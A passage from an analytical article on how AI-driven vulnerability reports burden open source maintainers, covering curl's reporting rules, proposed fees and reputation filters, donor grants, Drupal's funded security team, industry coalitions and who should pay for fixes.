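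The defence is that these flaws are, in Stenberg's words, "not terrible". This is convincing for Low ones, which are hard to exploit even with full instructions. It is less convincing for Medium ones, which, according to the policy, usually need something else to happen before they become serious. An attacker who already has a second flaw may be able to use it to meet that condition.

Somebody could also file a serious flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem. That was a safe assumption about people who wanted $10,000 or an impressive CVE, but it may be less safe for an automated scanner that rates nearly everything Low, as Anthropic's did in November.

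That scanner's 45 findings were the rule's first big test. With a script and a lot of manual work, Stenberg turned them into separate public issues, spread over several days to spare his colleagues. The maintainers "worked fiercely" until they had judged every one. When he wrote about it, eleven of the reported bugs still had no fix. He gave no figure for how much outsiders had helped, and he asked readers to comment on reports, propose fixes and review advisories. Six weeks after the rule took effect, there is no evidence that it has reduced the maintainers' workload.

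Curl has also narrowed what counts as a vulnerability, which saves it the work of writing advisories. Its policy excludes, among other things, small memory leaks, most crashes that a hostile server can cause, and faults that appear only when a program uses curl in a way that contradicts its documentation. Curl also closes reports of minor flaws that affect only releases more than three years old. Reporters can appeal a refusal to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system. *A CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one such appeal, made in February over a bug that curl had fixed without assigning a CVE number. MITRE decided in curl's favour. This is only one case, but it suggests that a project can refuse to treat a far-fetched flaw as a vulnerability and have its decision upheld.

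The Linux kernel had already started directing most AI findings to its public channels, partly to reduce duplicates, and curl might see the same benefit. But the kernel later received a flood of minor AI-prompted fixes. The new rules may have eased the load on the few people on the private list, but someone still had to review the findings, and many went to developers elsewhere in the project. A similar shift could be harder for curl, which has far fewer developers to share that work.

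### Fees, reputations and reproducers

When asked at FOSDEM what a project without a bounty could do, Stenberg said there were many ways to limit reports, but all of them also made it harder to report real flaws. The proposed limits differ mostly in which reporters they would keep out.

The most popular proposal is an entry fee. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if the bug proved real, and called the scheme a possible "cash cow". It would have earned curl little. The project's 181 reports in 2025 would have brought in $1,810, less $180 for about nine real vulnerabilities. At Stenberg's estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, the remaining $1,630 or so comes to between 75 cents and $6 an hour.

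A fee is more useful as a deterrent. Someone with a 5% chance of being right, the average for curl in 2025, could expect to lose $9 per report, while a careful researcher who is right four times out of five could expect to gain $6. The scheme rewards people who know how good their findings are, which most chatbot users in 2025 didn't.

It fits the reports of 2026 much less well. About 16% were vulnerabilities in the spring, and through the year roughly 43% have been real bugs that pose no security risk. If the $20 were paid only for vulnerabilities, many people who helped curl fix a bug would lose their money. If it were paid for other bugs too, the average sender would profit by nearly $2 and have no reason to stop.

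A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, raised another objection in January. Bounties exist partly to stop people from selling flaws to someone else, the commenter wrote, and a fee with no guarantee of a refund would encourage them to sell. This matters mostly for serious flaws, because hardly anyone would buy a flaw that curl rates Low.

Node.js filtered reporters by reputation, requiring a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a person's earlier reports. Curl's wish list for a reporting system also includes limits on how often someone can report and how new an account may be. Such limits would stop a banned user from coming back the next day under another name. But Stenberg says most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never sent it anything, so a strict threshold would turn away many honest newcomers. Reputation isn't very reliable either,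 since the invented WebSocket flaw of 2023 came from an account in good standing.

Requiring a reproducer lets maintainers judge the report rather than the person who sent it. In the guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg asks for a self-contained script or program that triggers the flaw. Maintainers need one to understand the problem and later to test the fix, so they have to write it themselves if the reporter doesn't. He also asks for a patch, even one that gets only 80% of the way, and for an opening paragraph written by a human. He argues that a person who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences hasn't understood it well enough to report it.

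In 2025, a strict rule requiring reproducers would have exposed many fabricated reports, if somebody ran the code. It would stop few reports now, because a model can usually write a working reproducer after a prompt or two, but it still saves time on each report. The rule works poorly for logic errors, where nothing crashes and people disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw.

HackerOne's Hai Triage service, described in *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*, uses AI agents to flag duplicates and pick out likely threats before human analysts validate them. This could help a project with a hundred reports of the same five bugs, and it would have helped curl a great deal in 2025. Curl's harder problem now is deciding whether an accurately described bug endangers anyone, and Stenberg finds the models bad at judging this.

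## Can the donors' money and tools relieve maintainers?

Even with limits on intake, somebody still has to read the reports that get through and fix the real flaws. The March grant was meant to help with that work. In the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman said that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" that AI tools were causing for open source security teams. He still supported the plan, saying that OpenSSF has the resources to support projects that will help overworked maintainers triage and process AI-generated reports.

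### What the March money has paid for

Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF have described plenty of work since March, but their public reports don't show which grants or other work the $12.5 million paid for. Both also have other income, so the March donors may not have funded all of it.

The most likely large use of the March grant is a programme of Security Engineers in Residence (SEIRs), which Alpha-Omega started in May 2026. Each engineer has a contract with an organisation that looks after an ecosystem, such as a programming language and its packages, and Alpha-Omega pays for it with a grant. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* counts 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems, including Rust, PHP, Node.js, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. The first contracts ran for six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six. If all 26 engineers worked full time at an assumed $200,000 a year each, the programme would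 cost $5.2 million over twelve months, about two fifths of the March grant. Some work part time, so the true cost is probably lower.

The engineers check findings before a maintainer sees them, help write fixes and step in when a project suddenly gets many reports. At the Rust Foundation, Jacob Finkelman built a database of Rust packages to decide which mattered most, scanned more than 200 of the top ones and worked with the packages' owners to fix the valid findings. He also advises every project to publish one sentence on what its code is and isn't for. Such a sentence could have spared Ines the report about Calread crashing when a program passes it no file. At OSTIF, a nonprofit that organises security audits, a team of six is working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues.

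Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will validate, triage or remediate about 7,300 findings in six months. It extrapolated this number from surveys that each covered two weeks, and says the number is unaudited. The number is at least plausible, because 26 people working full time for six months have about 26,000 hours, or three and a half hours per finding, which is within Robinson's range of two to eight. But a finding that an engineer rejects in ten minutes counts the same as one that takes a week to fix, so the total doesn't measure how many flaws are fixed.

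OpenSSF has mostly produced training and guidance. OpenSSF (2026) announced a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI in November, and there is a free course on the same subject. OpenSSF's *Apply Now* (2026) offers twelve-week mentorships at nine projects from January 2027. All nine are security projects, so the newcomers will mostly work on security software rather than an overloaded library like libxml2. The course should help Alpha-Omega reach its 100,000 maintainers, although a volunteer with three hours a week has to give up some triage to take it.

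Later grants should be easier to follow because Alpha-Omega now awards money in quarterly rounds and requires each project it funds to publish a short monthly report. It doesn't set fixed milestones in its agreements, reasoning that maintainers are the best judges of progress in their own projects. That seems right for volunteers, but it will make the results hard to compare.

### What happened at Drupal

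Drupal, a system for building websites, has published the most detailed results of any SEIR grant. Its funded team started in June and worked alongside the volunteer security team. Some members wrote fixes, others reviewed them, and others maintained the release systems. The aim was to find out whether such a team could protect maintainers from a surge in AI-assisted reports.

Drupal published 256 security advisories from June to October, more than in the previous 30 months combined, according to *256 Advisories in Five Months* (Farriss, 2026). The monthly number rose from about 8 in early 2026 to 28 in June, 74 in September and 106 in October. Farriss, who works for the Drupal Association, says the decision to fund the whole process kept the volunteers' work moving.

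The number of advisories is a better measure than the number of findings, because somebody has to assess each flaw and prepare a notice before an advisory can appear. Volunteers who used to publish eight a month would have struggled to publish 106 without help. But the funded team also looks for flaws. It filed more than 30 issues and resolved 10 in its first six weeks, so it caused part of the increase itself. There is also no similar project without a grant to compare Drupal with.

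The grant also didn't prevent a shortage of money for releasing fixes. In November, *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain* (Abbas, 2026) reported that Drupal would support each minor release for a shorter time because vulnerability reports were rising while money for release management was shrinking. Site owners now have roughly two months to move to a new minor release before security fixes for the old one stop. *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) describes how a finished fix may also be delayed because somebody has to prepare, test and package it for each supported version before people can install it.

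These accounts are compatible with Farriss's. Drupal's advisories cover add-on modules as well as the core system, so the team may have kept up with the modules while there were too few people to release the core. Donors who fund security engineers for a project should probably ask who will publish the engineers' fixes.

### How far $12.5 million goes

Anthropic's 5,087 reports give a rough idea of maintainers' workload. At two to eight hours each, assessing them would take between about 10,000 and 41,000 hours, or 5 to 20 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year, not counting the time to fix any bugs. The March grant comes to about $2,460 per report.

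If a security engineer's time costs $100 an hour, assessing all the reports would cost $1 million to $4 million. If half of them need a fix, and each fix takes the 20 hours assumed for the hypothetical project earlier, fixing them would add about 51,000 hours and $5.1 million. The grant could cover both and leave at least $3 million.

The calculation assumes that one person assesses each report, whereas curl uses three or four. It also applies Robinson's estimate to reports that are often better than the ones he had in mind, so the upper figure is less likely. The 20 hours and the 50% are guesses, and doubling either would use up most or all of what is left.

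It leaves out far more than it includes. Anthropic is only one finder. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), the team behind OpenSSL, the encryption library, said its security inbox had grown from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, or about 840 a year at that rate. Anthropic also had about 28,000 candidates that nobody outside the company had reviewed.

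Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers by the Node.js engineer Ulises Gascón, cites 88,601 CVEs in 2026 by 29 October, up 125% from the same date in 2025. Its forecast for the full year is about 100,000. Many are in commercial software, but if a quarter of the year's total were in open source projects, the March grant would come to $500 for each, or five hours of an engineer's time. That would pay for triage, but seldom for a fix and a release.

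So the grant is large enough to clear one company's reports but much too small to clear everyone's. Even clearing one company's reports would require engineers who can find their way around 680 different projects, and that skill is harder to buy than working hours.

### Project Glasswing's cash and credits

Three weeks after the March announcement, Anthropic offered much more help, mostly as credits for using its models. It committed up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, also listed donations of $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open source projects. At Anthropic's prices, the credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the cash.

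Maintainers can't use credits for living expenses such as rent, but they can use them to have a model search code, check a finding or draft a patch. The effect on their workload depends on which of these uses people choose. Zemlin expected finding and patching together to reduce the burden "dramatically" and leave maintainers more time for their own code. He reported that Kroah-Hartman, at first a sceptic, had come to think some AI-made patches were "pretty good". The praise is second-hand, and Zemlin heads an organisation that was a partner in the project, but Kroah-Hartman doesn't flatter and has reviewed an enormous number of patches.

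Vulnerabilities have proved easier to find than to fix. The Next Web (2026) reported that Glasswing's models had found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that patching couldn't keep up. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This admission is good evidence because Anthropic had an incentive to describe its own programme more favourably.

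By then Anthropic had changed what it was offering. In August it put another $35 million of credits into a Defender Advantage Fund, which supports three kinds of work:

- patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects
- automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy
- designs that rule out whole classes of attack

The order of that list matters. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The whole fund could pay for 1,750 such searches. At thirty findings each, they would produce more than 50,000 findings, and one person would need about 52 years just to assess them at two hours each. Spending the same credits on patches for flaws that maintainers have already confirmed would shorten the queue, provided that someone reviews the patches.

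### Shared response teams

Several coalitions formed in the summer of 2026 to act as intermediaries between those who find vulnerabilities and the maintainers. The Linux Foundation launched one of them, Akrites, on 25 June. Its 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one, include AI companies, banks, telephone companies and security firms. Alpha-Omega provides seed funding, so some of the March grant may have gone to Akrites, but the Linux Foundation (2026) did not state the amount.

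Akrites is meant to be one security team for many projects. Its members report the flaws they find to a shared response team, which can merge duplicates and arrange a fix with the project's maintainers. The maintainers then deal with one partner instead of several companies that may send conflicting patches for the same flaw. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort". That could have helped users of libxml2 after Nick Wellnhofer left.

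This addresses duplicate reports and abandoned code. It can do little about reports from people outside the coalition, and much of the duplication on the kernel's list came from unconnected people running the same tools. A confidential process also loses some of the benefits that curl and the kernel now get from handling minor flaws in public, although secrecy is easier to justify for serious flaws.

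The launch announcement contained commitments but no results. In it, Varun Badhwar of the security company Endor Labs, a founding member, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open source vulnerabilities validated in recent months had a patch. By November, 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported had one, but the two figures cover different sets of flaws, so comparing them doesn't show what Akrites achieved.

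Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by Chainguard, reported that by late June it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). That is one patch for every ten findings and about four per project. A maintainer would much rather receive four patches than forty findings, but projects still have to accept the patches. Athena also plans to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before it makes the flaws public, so people who use those versions would be protected first.

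Poireault counted at least five such efforts announced within two months. IBM and Red Hat are backing one of them, Lightwell, with $5 billion, 400 times the March grant. It concentrates on the open source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. In July the US government added its own programme, Gold Eagle, which is supposed to become a national clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Each coalition wants to spare maintainers uncoordinated reports, but if the coalitions don't share their lists, a maintainer could receive reports of the same flaw from several clearinghouses.

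### Fewer reports, better checked

GitHub and Microsoft tried another approach in the pilot that Wolf and Cochran described in November. The pilot cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Its tool, codenamed MDASH, comes from a Microsoft team that includes members of Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest to build systems that find and patch bugs automatically. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH in May as a limited preview.

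In MDASH, one group of agents scans the code, another debates whether the suspected flaws are real, and others validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit them, as InfoQ (2026) explains. When Microsoft ran it on two Windows components with known past vulnerabilities, it found 96% of them in one component and all of them in the other. These tests don't measure how many false findings it produces or how many real flaws its filtering discards.

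The filtering saves maintainers a lot of time. If "thousands" means only 2,000, the six projects would have received an average of 333 raw findings each. At two hours per finding, assessing them would have taken each project 667 hours, compared with 33 hours for its share of the 99. People or models still had to check the findings first, but that work fell to two companies with the resources to do it. The figure of 99 shows how much the pilot filtered, but not how many flaws the projects fixed.

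Maintainers choose whether to use Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sent curl the 45 findings in November. If they opt in, Anthropic's strongest models scan their project regularly and propose patches.

Asking volunteers for permission is clearly better than sending them unsolicited reports. But Anthropic had already used the same tool to find curl's most serious flaw of the year before curl signed up. Declining the scans also doesn't stop other people from searching, so a project that opts out may only end up hearing about its flaws from someone less careful.

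### Who should pay

One view is that AI companies caused the problem and are now paying a small part of its cost. Kroah-Hartman directly blamed "AI tools" in his statement. Stormy Peters, who heads open source strategy at AWS, one of the donors, came close to agreeing in the March announcement, saying that "the same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them". If this view is right, the grant is closer to compensation than to charity, and the donors shouldn't get much credit for it.

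The reply is that the flaws are older than the models. No AI company wrote the 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD. Reports from people overwhelmed Wellnhofer, and FFmpeg's backlog came mostly from ordinary fuzzing. Badhwar similarly says that finding vulnerabilities was never the hard part. On this account, AI companies have only exposed old flaws, and the people who let them build up should pay to fix them.

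Both sides are partly right. A flaw may exist because a developer made a mistake in 1999, but forty reports with forty deadlines arrive in the same month because the finder chooses when to search, how many reports to send and how much to check first. It seems fair that a company that sends thousands of reports should pay for checking them and drafting fixes, even though it didn't create the flaws. This argument applies to AI companies that report flaws, but it is a much weaker reason for them to fund open source in general.

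The need for general upkeep is a better reason to charge the companies that use the software, because they would need someone to maintain curl or libxml2 even if nobody reported another flaw. The difficulty is that companies can benefit from this work without paying for it. When curl closed its inbox in July, no company bought a support contract to stay covered.

A coalition can reduce free riding by asking every member to contribute engineers or money, as Akrites does. Regulation may also encourage companies to contribute. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required vulnerability reporting since 11 September, mainly from companies that sell products containing software. A company that has to report flaws in its product has more reason to care who maintains its open source components. But it can also satisfy its customers with a private fix, which doesn't help volunteer maintainers if they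 never receive it. Mehran Farimani, who runs the security company RapidFort, warned at the launch of Akrites against splitting open source up "behind proprietary walls".

Stenberg doesn't expect anyone to rescue curl. In his post about the pressure on the project in May, he wrote that "all we can do is swim, there are no life boats for us". No company owns curl and it belongs to no umbrella organisation, which he said gives it "maximum freedom" but sometimes leaves it a little short of strength. He admitted to envying projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them got attention and then money to hire full-time engineers.

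He has a point about how the money flows. Alpha-Omega places its SEIRs through organisations such as the Rust Foundation, and curl has no such parent organisation. Standalone projects can apply for the quarterly grants, so curl could apply in January and, if successful, receive the money by the end of March. In return, it would have to submit monthly reports, attend monthly meetings and publish three blog posts. Stenberg already writes several posts a month, so this might add little to his workload. For Ines and her colleague, it could take up a good part of the time the grant was meant to free.

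### Money, checked reports, patches or people

The hypothetical project from earlier allows a rough comparison. It receives 20 reports a month, of which 16% are valid, and its maintainers can spare 60 hours a month. As before, assessing a report takes an assumed 4 hours, or 1 with good evidence, and fixing a flaw takes 20 hours, or 5 with a good patch.

| Help | Hours left for the maintainers each month |
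|---|---|
| None | 144 |
| A good patch with every valid report | 96 |
| Someone removes the false reports | 77 |
| Someone removes the false reports, and the rest come with good evidence | 67 |
| The same, with good patches too | 19 |
| A half-time engineer who knows the code | 64 |

Patches and checking together reduce the work to 19 hours, which two volunteers could manage, but either one alone leaves too much. The best evidence from a real project is still Mozilla's experience with Anthropic's reports, which came with test cases and proposed patches. Patches that aren't screened first can add to the workload, as Jakub Kicinski found when AI-prompted fixes of little importance flooded the kernel's networking code.

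A half-time engineer saves the maintainers slightly more time than filtering with good evidence, and can also handle reports from careless strangers, who won't check them. At $100 an hour, that engineer would cost $96,000 a year. The March grant could pay for about 130 of them for a year, but Alpha-Omega wants to reach 10,000 projects. Engineers are therefore the right help for a limited number of critical projects, or for ecosystems where one engineer can serve many packages, as Finkelman does for Rust. Drupal's 106 advisories in October are the strongest sign so far that this works.

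Tools deserve more caution. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of software teams, found that false positives from scanning tools increased workloads by 30%. Those teams aren't necessarily open source volunteers, who probably have less time for false alarms. Gascón's guide also suggests that a patch-writing tool would leave maintainers with much of the work, because he thinks writing a patch is usually easier than judging whether the reported flaw is real and is one the project tries to protect against. That judgment depends on knowing what the project is for.

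Cash is the most flexible form of help but the slowest to take effect. Stenberg thought in May that it was already too late for money to help in the short term, and Wellnhofer offered to train new maintainers but had no candidates. A newcomer needs months to learn the code and longer to earn access to private reports. The current SEIR contracts run only until about May 2027. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, whose packages went from one CVE in January to 80 in August, has said the work needs sustained funding.
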